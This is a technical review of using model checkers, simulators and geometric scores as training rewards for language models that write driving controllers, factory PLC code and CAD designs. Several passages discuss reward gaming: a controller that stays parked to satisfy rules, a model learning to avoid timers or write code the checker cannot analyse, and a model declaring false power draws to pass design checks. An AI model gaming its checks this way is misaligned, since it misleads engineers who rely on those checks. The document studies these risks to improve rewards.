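A controller that always chooses "stop" would satisfy 12 of the 15 rules. Eight of the nine safety rules forbid turning or going straight under some condition, so a stopped car can't break them. The ninth requires the car to choose one of its four actions at every moment, and stopping is one of them. Three of the six liveness rules require the car to stop eventually, which it does immediately. The controller fails the other three, which require the car to move after a green light or at a clear stop sign.

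The parked car therefore satisfies 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, compared with 60% for the untrained model's controllers, so it would be the preferred answer when paired with a typical early attempt. If the list contained only prohibitions, the parked car would get a perfect score. None of the five rules in the CARLA test requires movement, so a parked car would have scored 100% there.

The comparison is even less favourable at a junction with a stop sign and no traffic light. One rule forbids going straight unless the light is green, even at junctions without one. A controller that stops, waits for a gap and drives straight across breaks this rule, so it can satisfy at most 14 rules. If NuSMV checks this scene alone, the parked car also satisfies 14, because the rules about green lights hold trivially.

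The published controllers do turn when the way is clear, so there is no sign that this training taught the model to stay still, but other driving systems have learned to do so. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks in CARLA with a popular reward that adds up scores for speed, position and direction. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a car stopped there kept earning reward. Some networks learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and wait for the next red. With larger training batches, the networks learned not to drive at all on many routes.

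Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a product. At each step, the reward is

*r* = *RC* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … − *T*

Here *RC* is the share of the route completed in that step. Each *p* is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and lower if it does not. *T* is a penalty for a collision or running a red light, which also ends the drive. A parked car gets no reward, however many rules it obeys. With the larger batches, the new reward led to a driving score of 38 out of 100, compared with 2 for the old one. With smaller batches, the old reward led to the higher score, 34 compared with 21, because it gave the networks more guidance.

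Rewards can also favour movement too strongly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and found that seven of nine published reward functions scored the crash higher.

A successor with traffic rules in its reward also became more cautious. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model that turns camera images into throttle and steering commands. Their reward averages three checks from the UK Highway Code (speed, following distance and giving way) and subtracts a penalty for departing from an expert driver's action. The reward gives no credit for completing the trip.

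The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6% in the best of three versions. Slowing down helps with all three checks. When driving straight, this version braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated 4% of the time, compared with about 10%. Its commands also moved closer to the expert's, so the extra braking may simply be better driving. The team tested the model on recorded scenes and had it predict only the next five time steps in each, so the results can't show whether the car would reach its destination in reasonable time.

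*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards robot plans for reaching their goal as well as for safety. A successful plan scores 1, a safe plan that misses its goal scores between −0.3 and −0.1, and an unsafe plan scores between −0.6 and −0.4. A safe plan that makes no progress scores −0.2, and GRPO can still reinforce it if no plan in its group succeeds. Some constraints require an event, such as an inspection, so a plan that does nothing is unsafe under them.

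In practice, GRPO did not lead the models to produce mostly idle plans. Success rates across three models rose from 59–67% after supervised training to 70.5–76% after GRPO, and at most 7.5% of the final plans were safe but missed their goal. Successful plans were already common when GRPO began, which may have helped.

### Translation, scene and weights

The published code for the 2023 study contains another translation error. The untrained model's steps for the right turn mention a car from the left, but the NuSMV version tests for a car from the right. If the team used this code to score the answer, the verdict applied to a different controller. A model checker cannot detect such a mismatch because it checks only the translated version.

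Some translation errors are easy to detect because the output fails to compile. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), which uses language models to write formal models, this happened in 25% of cases with the strongest single language model. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) avoids translating new rules into logic. It trains a small network on a model checker's verdicts to predict when a language model has correctly judged whether a plan obeys a rule in plain English. The network was right more than 90% of the time, but using its predictions to rank plans for training brings back a learned grader, whose errors the planner could learn to exploit.

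The checker can also miss faults because of what the scene model leaves out. Before training, Llama 2's instructions for a left turn were to wait for a green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. After training, the controller turns as soon as the arrow is green, without waiting for oncoming traffic. It reportedly passes all 15 rules, although one forbids any turn while a car is coming from the left. That is possible only if the scene model never includes such a car during a green arrow, which means it leaves out drivers who run a red light.

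Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the model includes every change the real system allows. The guarantee also assumes every action succeeds, so a car told to stop has no braking distance in the model. When Xu and colleagues tried their plans on a real robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30, but only 14 of those worked. In the other five, the arm misplaced a block or could not reach the stack. More detailed models would catch more faults, but the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exhaustive checking becomes intractable as plans and vocabularies grow.

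Finally, the 2023 study counts every rule equally, although some overlap. The unsafe right turn on red breaks three rules, which cover right turns, turns in either direction and right turns without a green light. Driving straight at a pedestrian on a green light breaks only one, provided the car eventually stops. Training will therefore favour a controller that drives at the pedestrian over an otherwise equal one that makes the unsafe turn.

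Chang and colleagues instead rank 19 rules and weight each by 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. In a strict ranking, breaking one rule then adds a larger penalty than breaking all the lower ones together. With four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Their default ranking agreed with human preferences between pairs of drives about 81% of the time, close to the 84% agreement between a typical individual and the group.

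The preferences still depend on how each rule is worded. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road changed 69 of them. The default ranking puts progress and passenger comfort last, so a parked car that breaks only the progress rule would rank above one that reaches its destination after briefly speeding. Users can move progress higher, for example for an ambulance on duty.

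## Factory controller code that passes its checks and fails in the plant

Haag, Fuchs and colleagues at Siemens trained a language model to write code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run conveyors, pumps and robot grippers (*Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, 2024). The model wrote Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal. Public training data contains very little Structured Text, so the researchers had GPT-4 convert Python exercises into it. They then began by training Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on these exercises and on examples from a PLC code library.

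Nine rounds of further training followed. In each round, the model wrote 15 programs for each task. A compiler rejected invalid code, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the remaining programs did what the task asked. The team then applied DPO to pairs of approved and rejected programs. The judge, which they describe as a "soft substitute for unit tests", was allowed to "tolerate minor mistakes". This is risky for control code because a single reversed condition can start a motor at the wrong time.

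The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%. About 39% both compiled and did what the task asked, according to GPT-4's grading. The study did not run the programs or prove anything about them, so the 39% figure depends on that grading.

Tools for checking what PLC code does already existed. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reports that PLCverif, a verification tool from the physics laboratory CERN, has been in use since 2019. But a model checker such as PLCverif needs properties to check, and somebody would have had to write them for the 1,000 training tasks, most of which were converted Python exercises.

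Other systems use formal checkers to guide repairs rather than to train models. In LLM4PLC, which came out before the Siemens study, a language model writes a plan and a formal model of that plan, which a model checker then examines. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agents4PLC* that this leaves the code itself unproved. Their own system translates the finished code for the model checker and returns any errors to the language model, which tries again. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compare several such systems, but neither describes one that trains on a formal checker's verdicts for PLC code. Their results therefore indicate how well these checks might work as rewards, but not what training on them would achieve.

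### How a PLC program runs

A PLC runs its program in repeated scans, which usually take 1 to 100 milliseconds each. In each scan, it reads all its inputs, runs the program from top to bottom with those inputs held fixed, and then sends the outputs to the equipment. If the program assigns an output twice in one scan, the equipment receives only the second value. Variables keep their values from one scan to the next.

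The following lines of Structured Text close a gripper, wait and then raise it:

```
Grip := Grip OR Start;
GripTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := GripTimer.Q;
```

The first line turns `Grip` on when someone presses the start button, and keeps it on afterwards because the old value of `Grip` is part of the condition. The second line runs an on-delay timer. Its output, `Q`, turns on once its input has been on for 150 milliseconds, and turns off as soon as the input does. The third line raises the gripper when the timer finishes.

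Real programs also contain interlocks, which block an action unless a condition is met. Changing the last line to `Lift := GripTimer.Q AND DoorClosed;` would keep the gripper down while a safety door is open. A compiler accepts the program with or without this interlock.

### What counts as a verified pass

When the user supplies no formal properties, Agents4PLC has a language model write them. In one published example, the program should control a light that is on when button 1 is pressed and button 2 is not. The property shown for it requires the light to be on if button 1 is on and button 2 is off at the end of a scan. A program that leaves the light on permanently would also satisfy this property by itself.

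Liu and colleagues tested the system on 23 tasks with properties that people had written and checked. With GPT-4o, all the programs compiled, but 8 of the 16 easy programs and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed verification. The benchmark later grew to 117 tasks. Tu and colleagues, who work mainly at the manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA, used it for *SemaPLC*.

PLC engineers first audited the benchmark and found defective checks in 43 of the 117 tasks. Some properties contained wrong constants or contradicted each other, and others were always true. After further review, the team had revised 53 tasks, some because the written requirement was unclear. Used as a training reward, the original checks would have penalised some correct programs and given credit for properties that no program could violate.

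The revised benchmark has 607 properties, or about five per task. A program gets a "verified pass" if PLCverif proves at least 80% of its properties. On a task with five properties, a program can therefore violate one, even the interlock, and still pass. *SemaPLC* averaged a verified-pass rate of 72.6% across seven language models, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC and 30.2% for LLM4PLC.

### Inconclusive verdicts on timers

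PLCverif sometimes cannot determine whether a program satisfies a property, because it cannot translate part of the program or runs out of time. The verified-pass measure counts such a property as unsatisfied.

Tu and colleagues measured how often property checks were inconclusive in a separate pool of 1,293 programs produced by *SemaPLC*. Among programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers, 24.3% of properties were inconclusive. Only 32 of the programs contained an on-delay timer, and all 174 of their properties were inconclusive, mostly because the tools did not support the property's form or could not translate the program.

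No one in these studies trained a model on such verdicts, but the GRPO formula suggests what would happen. Suppose a task calls for a two-second delay, and six of eight attempts use a timer. Their properties are all inconclusive, so they get no reward even if they are correct. The other two leave out the delay but satisfy enough of the other properties to pass. They get advantages of +1.73, while the six with timers get −0.58, so the model would learn to avoid timers. If all eight attempts used a timer, the model would learn nothing from the task because every attempt would get the same reward.

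The model might also learn to build its own timer by counting scans. A model checker can often analyze a simple counter like this. At 10 milliseconds per scan, 200 scans take two seconds, but if scans took 12 milliseconds on the real controller, the delay would be 2.4 seconds.

Leaving inconclusive properties out of the score could instead teach the model to write code that the checker cannot analyze. A program that satisfies three properties and violates two would score 60%. If it contained a construct that made the two violated properties inconclusive, it would score 100%. It would be safer to send inconclusive programs to another check, such as a simulation.

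The timer results reflect this set of tools, not a limit of model checking. In *ESBMC-PLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) combined PLCverif with a different model checker, NuSMV, and a library that defines the standard timers, and got the correct verdict on all ten timer programs they tried.

### Similar structure, different behaviour

Tu and colleagues also tested whether generated code works inside a larger project. They prepared 65 tasks based on descriptions of ten industrial plants. A structure score measures whether the program text contains the expected elements, such as a particular constant or function call. A behaviour score comes from running the program alongside a hidden reference in up to six scenarios and comparing their outputs. The table gives averages over the seven language models:

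| System | Programs that compile | Structure score (0–100) | Behaviour score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| *SemaPLC* | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The three earlier systems had similar structure scores, and LLM4PLC, which scored highest on structure, scored lowest on behaviour. Part of the gap between structure and behaviour scores comes from code that does not compile, which can still contain the right words but gets zero for behaviour. But compilation explains little of the gap for GPT-5.5, because at least 98.5% of its programs compiled under every system. Its behaviour scores were still only 54.5 to 65.4, while its structure scores were all above 84.

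One of the tasks concerns flow control in an oil refinery. When the flow is low, the controller must use a setpoint (target value) of 500. When the flow transmitter fails, it must use 2500, and the failure takes priority if both conditions hold. The program from Agents4PLC compiled but handled the priority wrongly. In simplified form, it did the following:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
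IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500; END_IF;
```

Each line is correct on its own, and a test of either condition alone would pass. When both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first, and the controller uses 500. Reversing the lines would correct the fault. The structure score could not detect this fault if it only checked for the two constants.

The first program from *SemaPLC* compiled too, but it used 2500 in both cases. *SemaPLC* ran the program with low flow switched on, got 2500 instead of 500, and had the language model repair it. The new version passed both the low-flow and transmitter-fault tests.

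The behaviour score excludes outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults, so a model trained on it would get no reward for making the alarms work. It also requires outputs to match the reference exactly at each sampled moment, which could penalise a correct program that switches an output slightly earlier.

### A gripper that lifts too soon

A generated program can match a reference program even if neither can operate the equipment. Kim and colleagues therefore connected generated programs to simulated plants. After each scan, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces according to the program's outputs, then calculates the sensor readings for the next scan. *PLCWorld* contains 100 tasks, each with several operating conditions, such as faster or slower devices, for a total of 473 cases.

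One of their examples is a program like the gripper code above, which waits for a fixed time before lifting. They give no timings for it, but another of their tasks has 10-millisecond scans and a gripper that takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close. With those figures and the 150-millisecond wait, two grippers within the permitted range would behave as follows:

| Scan | Time | Program | Gripper that needs 120 ms | Gripper that needs 180 ms |
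|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | `Grip` turns on, timer starts | Starts closing | Starts closing |
| 13 | 120 ms | Timer still running | Holds the part | Still closing |
| 16 | 150 ms | Timer finishes, `Lift` turns on | Rises with the part | Rises without the part |
| 19 | 180 ms | `Lift` stays on | Carries the part | Finishes closing, too late |

The commands come in the right order and the program's outputs are identical in both runs, so a test that compares only outputs could not distinguish them. If the gripper has a sensor that detects when it is holding a part, the last line of the program should be `Lift := Grip AND Holding;`. The lift would then start at scan 13 for the faster gripper and at scan 19 for the slower one.

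A model checker could catch the original fault without a simulated plant, but only if it is given the right property to check. Both versions satisfy "the lift never rises unless the grip command is on", but only the corrected version satisfies "the lift never rises unless the sensor reports a part". A model checker that tries every possible sequence of inputs would find one in which the sensor is still off at scan 16. Whoever writes the properties has to realize that the grip command can be on when the gripper isn't holding a part.

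### From easy tasks to shared equipment

Kim and colleagues gave each of six language models three attempts at every task, with no tools or feedback. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, which involve a single function such as picking up a part, and 84.09% of medium cases, which combine several functions in one job. Its success rate fell to 24.51% on hard cases, where independent jobs share equipment. The hard tasks also have many more inputs and outputs, so sharing equipment may not be the only reason for the drop.

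When the researchers reran the same programs with twice as long to finish, only 45 of the 2,429 failures that involved a missed deadline became successes. Some of these tasks also have deadlines for intermediate steps, which the researchers did not extend, but many of the programs had probably stopped making progress.

The study measures how many programs pass a preliminary check and then go wrong in the plant. It calls this the execution gap:

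execution gap = accepted cases with a failed task or a safety violation / all accepted cases

For GPT-5.5, the check accepted programs covering 1,393 cases. In 504 of these the task failed, and in another 16 the program completed the task but broke a safety rule. The gap is 520/1,393, or 37.33%.

The preliminary check covered only the program's format and its inputs and outputs. For example, it checked that the program had the required structure and did not overwrite a sensor reading. It was not a formal proof, so the 37.33% does not measure how often proved programs fail. The gap also excludes rejected programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gap was 30.68%, smaller than GPT-5.5's, but its programs passed the check in only 82.45% of cases, compared with 98.17% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 succeeded slightly more often over all cases.

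Systems that check and repair their code did not do consistently better in the plant than the underlying model alone. Kim and colleagues adapted four of them to *PLCWorld*, all using GPT-5.5. Overall success ranged from 52.9% for Agents4PLC to 63.0% for AutoPLC, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.5 alone. *SemaPLC*, which had led on its own benchmarks, reached 55.4%. None of these differences from GPT-5.5 alone is statistically clear, and the adapted versions may not perform as well as the originals.

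### When code and properties share a mistake

Agents4PLC was the only one of the four systems to check formal properties of the code itself. The table shows the results of its checks and what the same programs then did in the simulated plant:

| Result of the formal check | Tasks | Cases that succeeded in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| All usable properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 |
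| Properties that tested nothing | 6 | 16 of 26 |
| Timed out | 69 | 148 of 354 |

Programs that violated a property succeeded about 92% of the time, as often as programs that satisfied every property. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, but many of the generated properties evidently did not describe what the plant needed. A training reward based on them would have scored programs differently even though they worked about equally well. More than two thirds of the tasks produced no verdict within the two-minute limit, so they would have given little or no training signal.

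All three failures among the proved programs come from one task, in which a gripper must release a part onto a receiver. A sensor, X22, turns on when the receiver has the part. The language model's program uses X22 as a signal that the receiver is ready, and waits for it before opening the gripper. But X22 cannot turn on until the gripper opens, so the program waits forever. In the simulation, it held the part for all 1,600 scans.

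The workflow had derived its properties from the task description without using the code, but the language model misread the sensor the same way again. One property required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The program satisfies this property because it never opens the gripper.

The formal check could not expose the circular wait because it had no model of the plant. It let every input take any value at any time, so it included runs in which X22 turns on while the gripper is still closed. In those runs the gripper opens as intended, but the real receiver would never turn X22 on while the gripper is closed.

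Allowing every input sequence is a cautious choice for safety properties, since the plant can produce only some of those sequences. It is unsuitable for liveness properties, such as the equipment eventually finishing its work, because these depend on how the plant responds. The simulation recorded no safety violation for this program either, because the gripper did nothing.

As a training reward, these properties would favour the program that waits for ever over a correct one, which violates the property by opening the gripper before X22 turns on. Reinforcement learning would therefore strengthen the model's own misreading. This is an inference from one example, and Kim and colleagues do not estimate how common such shared mistakes are. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in *SemaPLC*, where one language model writes both the code and the expected results that guide repairs.

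### Separate properties and simulated plants

One remedy is to have someone else write the properties. *SemaPLC* does this for its final scores, which come from properties that the code-writing model never sees. A second author is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake but may make others, as the 43 defective tasks show. The method assumes that the second author understands both the requirement and the equipment.

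Even people who develop verification tools can write properties that contradict a program's purpose. Dantas and colleagues demonstrate *ESBMC-PLC+* on a program that runs motor A, waits two seconds, then stops it and starts motor B. Their first property forbids both motors from running at once. Their second forbids motor B from running while motor A is off. Together, they forbid motor B from ever running. The tool correctly reports that the program violates the second property, and the paper describes this as "a real safety defect". The fault is arguably in the specification, because the program is meant to switch from motor A to motor B. A program that never started motor B would satisfy both properties, so a reward based on them would favour it over the intended program.

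Simulating the plant avoids some of these problems, because a property written in terms of physical results does not depend on how the program reads a sensor. Checking the property "the part is on the receiver" would have exposed the circular wait. The evaluation in *PLCWorld* also accepts different ways of doing a task. It passed all 72 alternative programs that Kim and colleagues wrote for 67 of the tasks, and it caught each of 542 deliberately faulty programs under at least one operating condition. Many of the reference-based rewards for circuits had no comparable test of whether they accept correct alternatives.

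Simulation results still depend on an accurate model of the plant. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated devices with physical equipment, and the simulator leaves out contact forces and bending. It also tests only the listed operating conditions. Gripper code that waited 210 milliseconds instead of 150 would work with every gripper in the permitted range, but a worn gripper that needed 250 milliseconds would still drop the part. Unless the simulated conditions varied more widely than the real equipment does, an AI model trained in the simulator could learn fixed delays like this one, because they would earn as much reward as reading the sensor.

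### Verifiers that handle timers

Newer verifiers can give definite answers on programs that earlier tools could not process. *ESBMC-PLC* reads ladder diagrams, which are PLC programs drawn like electrical circuits. It tracks timers in milliseconds and can account for scans of varying length. It rejects constructs it doesn't support, because an approximate translation could produce a proof about a different program.

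An earlier version of the tool shows why refusing is safer. It ignored the timer in a traffic-light program, so the orange light never came on in the translated version. Every safety property about that light then held, even though the tool had not analysed the real program. *ESBMC-PLC* now also checks whether the situation a property describes can arise, and reports the proof as empty if it cannot.

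Dantas and colleagues proved 127 of 241 benchmark programs safe and found violations in 90, with no wrong verdicts. The median check took 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a training reward. They wrote most of the programs themselves, and had corrected one of the expected verdicts after an earlier run of the tool gave a different one.

The tool also found a fault in a stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial controller board. Pressing a button should toggle the light. The program first checks whether to switch the light on, then whether to switch it off. If the light is off, the first check turns it on and the second turns it off again in the same scan, so the button can never turn on the light.

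Several of the tool's limits would matter in training. It accepted only 28% of 413 ladder programs from public code repositories. It also cannot prove properties that depend on what happened over several scans unless someone supplies extra facts, although PLCverif with NuSMV proved such properties in the same study. Programs that the tool rejects or cannot prove would again count as inconclusive. For Structured Text, *ESBMC-PLC+* first converts the code to C, and Dantas and colleagues had tested this route only on the two-motor program.

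Above all, *ESBMC-PLC* lets the inputs take any value, as the check in Agents4PLC did. It can prove that a timer turns off an output within a stated time, but not that a gripper has closed by then. It would have accepted the program that waits for X22 if given the same properties to check.

### Proving the controller together with the plant

Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, bring the plant into the proof. Their tool translates Structured Text into the control part of a hybrid program, which combines the controller's separate steps with differential equations for the physical process. It can also translate in the other direction, from a proved hybrid program to PLC code. The proof itself takes place in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, and the statement to prove has the form

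*A* → [{*ctrl*; *plant*}*] *S*

Here *A* describes the starting conditions, *ctrl* is one pass through the controller's program, and *plant* is the physical change that follows. The star means these two steps repeat any number of times. The formula means that if *A* is true at the start, the safety property *S* is true however many times the steps repeat.

The paper's main example is a water tank at a treatment plant. The program checks the water level once a second and closes the inlet valve when the level reaches a trigger point. If the tank overflows at 1,000 millimetres and the water rises by 5 millimetres a second, a trigger at 998 is too high. The controller could read 997 and leave the valve open, and the water would reach 1,002 by the next check. To prevent this, the trigger must be no higher than 995.

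A model checker given only the program can prove that the program commands the valve to close whenever the reading reaches the trigger. This holds whether the trigger is 998 or 995, so the proof doesn't show which program is safe. The hybrid program includes how fast the tank fills, so a proof that the tank never overflows has to account for the rise between readings. Engineers had originally chosen the trigger levels by experiment, but the proof gives a formula for safe ones.

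*HyPLC* depends on someone supplying correct equations for the plant. If the real valve took two seconds to close but the equations assumed it closed instantly, the tank in the example could overflow despite a valid proof. The method also assumes exact arithmetic, although a PLC rounds its numbers, and it assumes that the controller runs a single task at fixed intervals. Garcia and colleagues proved on paper that their translation rules preserve safety, but they did not formally verify the software that applies the rules. To use such proofs as a training reward, engineers would need plant equations for every task, and the model being trained could exploit any physical effect those equations left out.

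## Mechanical, building and circuit-board designs with few usable checkers

Language models can also write designs for physical products. CadQuery is a Python library for building three-dimensional solids, so a model can design a bracket in a few lines of code. A computer can easily check that the program runs, but checking that the bracket would do its job also requires information about the load it must carry, how it attaches and what it is made of. The collections of computer-aided design (CAD) models used for training mostly record shapes without this information.

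### Relations that geometry leaves out

Song (2026) argues in *Engineering as Code* that these fields have few usable checkers because of the format of their designs. CAD files and building models record what each component looks like and where it is, but not how the designer intends components to relate. If a pipe passes through a wall that has no opening in the model, a clash checker reports a collision. This may be a real mistake, or the designer may have planned an opening without drawing it. The geometry is identical in both cases, so even a better algorithm could not distinguish them.

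Many rules for building models also depend on names. A rule about ducts whose names begin with "DUCT-SUPPLY" works only if every designer follows that convention, so engineers often have to rename or rebuild parts of a model before checking it. Song argues that such checks come too late and need too much preparation to serve as a training reward. According to Song's "information representation hypothesis", AI lags in physical engineering mainly because designs lack a format that programs can check, not because AI models are too weak or physics is too complex.

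Song proposes writing designs as text in an Assembly Definition Language (ADL). Separate files define what each part is, how parts fit together or connect, and where they go. If a designer declares that a pipe should pass through a wall, the checker does not treat the overlap as a clash.

The rules are arranged in layers, starting with those that need the least computation. The lowest layers check syntax and required fields. The next checks that references exist and interfaces match, and the one after that applies engineering rules such as power limits. The last automatic layer looks for collisions by treating each part as a box. Precise geometry checks, physical simulation and an engineer's approval remain separate steps.

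### Checking an equipment rack

Song's main example is a telecommunications rack, a cabinet with numbered slots. These lines, adapted from Song's examples, describe a server product and mount one such server in a rack:

```yaml
# Product
model: example-server
tdp_w: 600
height_u: 2

# Mounting
child: SERVER-1
parent: RACK-1
type: rack-mount-19inch
at: {u_span: 2, u_start: 10}
```

The server draws 600 watts and occupies slots 10 and 11. The following designs would each break one of the prototype's rules, with weights and capacities chosen for illustration:

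| Rule | What the checker compares | Design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | The types of the two connecting parts | An SFP28 optical module in an SFP+ port |
| Power budget | Total power of the connected devices with the supply's capacity | Four 600-watt servers on a 2,000-watt supply |
| Slot conflict | The slots that devices occupy | One server in slots 10 and 11, another in 11 and 12 |
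| Load | Total weight with the rack's limit | Twenty 30-kilogram servers in a rack that holds 500 kilograms |

The twenty servers would fit in a 42-slot rack, so the slot rule alone would accept them. The power rule is 12 lines of Python and works on any ADL design because it finds power supplies by their declared type rather than by name.

Song says the prototype, piki, checks 64 rules on a rack design in under 200 milliseconds, although the detailed evaluation lists only 30 rules for that design. Checking either number in that time would be fast enough for a training reward. Three sample designs pass: the rack, a data centre in a container and a mechanical keyboard. Song first had to fix a misplaced cooler in the data centre and a fault in piki that discarded relative positions.

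Song then added 15 violations to the rack design, and piki found all of them with no false alarms. But piki already had a rule for each category of violation, so the test can't show which kinds of violations the rules miss. Song did not run a geometry-based checker for comparison.

The rack design that passed still received one warning, which gives the spacing between two racks as −600 millimetres, where the rule requires 600. A negative spacing would mean that the racks overlap, unless piki calculated it wrongly. A reward that counted only errors would ignore this warning.

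Nobody has yet trained a model on these rules, which Song leaves to future work. Such a model would write the declarations that the rules rely on, so it could pass the checks by writing false ones. ADL lets an individual server override its product's default values, so the model could make an overloaded power supply pass by declaring that a 600-watt server draws 100 watts. It could also declare an accidental clash to be intentional. Developers would need something like the integrity audit for Dafny programs, with the product data and permitted relations locked.

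### A bracket without a bolt hole

Other researchers already train models on geometry, usually by comparing each attempt with a target shape. In *Ortho2CAD* (2026), the reward is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two solids:

IoU = volume inside both solids / volume inside at least one of them

Identical solids score 1, and solids that do not touch score 0. *ConCAD* (2026) combines this with two smaller rewards:

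reward = 0.1 × execution + 0.3 × constraints + 1.0 × IoU

*CAD-Coder* (2025) instead uses Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart the two surfaces are. The reward is 1 for a nearly perfect match, falls to 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, and is 0 beyond that or if the program fails to run. A small additional reward is given for correct formatting.

Consider an L-shaped steel bracket. Each leg is 100 millimetres long on the outside, 60 wide and 10 thick, and has two 9-millimetre holes for 8-millimetre bolts. The bracket's volume is about 111,455 cubic millimetres. Leaving out one hole adds 636, so the IoU is 111,455/112,091, or 0.994. Other mistakes would score as follows:

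| Attempt | IoU |
|---|---|
| One hole 2 mm off centre | 0.997 |
| One hole missing | 0.994 |
| All holes correct, but both legs 0.2 mm too thick | 0.981 |
| All four holes missing | 0.978 |

The slightly thick bracket would probably work, yet it scores below the bracket with a missing hole, which cannot take its fourth bolt. The other bolt in the same leg would have to carry the whole load, and the bracket could pivot around it. A workshop that followed the design would have to drill the hole afterwards or scrap the part. The off-centre hole causes similar trouble because the bolt has only half a millimetre of play on each side.

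A small difference in score can still affect training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight were perfect, the bracket with the missing hole would get an advantage of −2.65. But when the attempts also differ in size or overall shape, those differences affect the advantages much more than the missing hole does.

*DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a local error on IoU shrinks with the cube of its size, so missing a hole half as wide and half as deep matters only an eighth as much. Its alternative score projects the generated and reference solids into three views, as in an engineering drawing, and compares the lines, including hidden ones. Under this score, missing the smaller hole matters half as much as missing the larger one. Among 1,188 CAD models from existing agents, 18.9%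 of those with an IoU of at least 0.95 fell below 0.95 on the drawing score, while the reverse happened in only 1.2% of cases. *MUSE* (2026) found that missing holes are common, with most language models making fewer holes than the reference designs have.

Chen and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on 153 other parts:

| Training reward | Valid solids | IoU | Drawing score |
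|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| Valid solid only | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.199 |
| IoU | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.263 |
| Drawing score | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.272 |

Rewarding the model for any valid solid produced more working programs but cruder shapes. Training on intersection over union (IoU) improved the drawing score almost as much as training on the drawing score itself. The average IoU was below 0.5, so the model's main problem was still errors in overall shape rather than in small holes.

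These rewards also did not measure absolute size. The model often got the scale wrong, so the team rescaled the solids before comparing them to avoid giving every attempt a reward of zero. A bracket half the intended size could therefore earn full reward.

Products with several parts need further checks. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) includes a proof that Chamfer distance cannot identify how an assembly fits together.

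### What a simulated load adds

Finite element analysis divides a solid shape into a mesh of small elements and calculates how they deform under load. *PhyCAD* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train language models that write CadQuery programs. Each task describes a part without exact dimensions and sets limits on its stress, displacement (how far any point moves) and mass.

The checker assigns each attempt a level *L*. Level 0 means that the program produced no valid solid, and level 1 that the solid had the wrong overall size or lacked a required feature. At level 2 the geometry passed but the simulation or a physical limit failed, and at level 3 everything passed. The training advantage is

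*A*ᵢ = (*L*ᵢ − mean level of the group) + 0.25 × *R*ᵢ

Here *R*ᵢ, between −1 and 1, ranks an attempt against others at the same level. Suppose four attempts reach levels 3, 2, 2 and 0, so the mean is 1.75. The first gets +1.25 and the last gets −1.75. If one of the two level-2 attempts is closer to all the limits, it gets +0.50 and the other gets 0. Ranking can never place an attempt above one at a higher level, but it still provides a signal when all four reach the same level.

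After supervised training, five small models met every requirement on 21.8–37.4% of 3,373 held-out tasks. Further training with a reward divided into levels raised this range to 39.5–58.1%. The weakest model rose from 21.8% to 39.5% with that reward, but fell to 18.8% when the team merged all the measurements into one reward without levels. Without special training or simulation feedback, Claude Opus 5 scored 7.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.5%.

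These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Load case.** The original CAD collection contains no loads, so a program invents them. It finds the two surfaces whose centres are farthest apart, fixes that end of the part and pulls the other with 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. A shelf bracket mainly has to resist bending, which this load may not test.
- **Material.** Every part uses the same steel, and the calculation assumes that it always springs back. The stress limit is the reference design's own stress plus 10%, rounded up. One published task allows only 3.9 megapascals, while ordinary structural steel withstands about 250 before it deforms permanently. A lighter part could therefore fail the check and still be perfectly safe.
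- **Mesh.** Calculated stress at a sharp inner corner can keep rising as the elements get smaller. The team uses the 99th percentile of stress by volume, which makes the result less sensitive to such points but leaves out the most heavily stressed 1%. In the L-shaped bracket, that is roughly as much metal as lies within a millimetre of the four hole edges, where cracks often start.
- **Tolerance.** The 10% margin allows for small numerical differences between simulations. The check uses the exact dimensions in the program, so it doesn't cover parts that come out slightly too thin.

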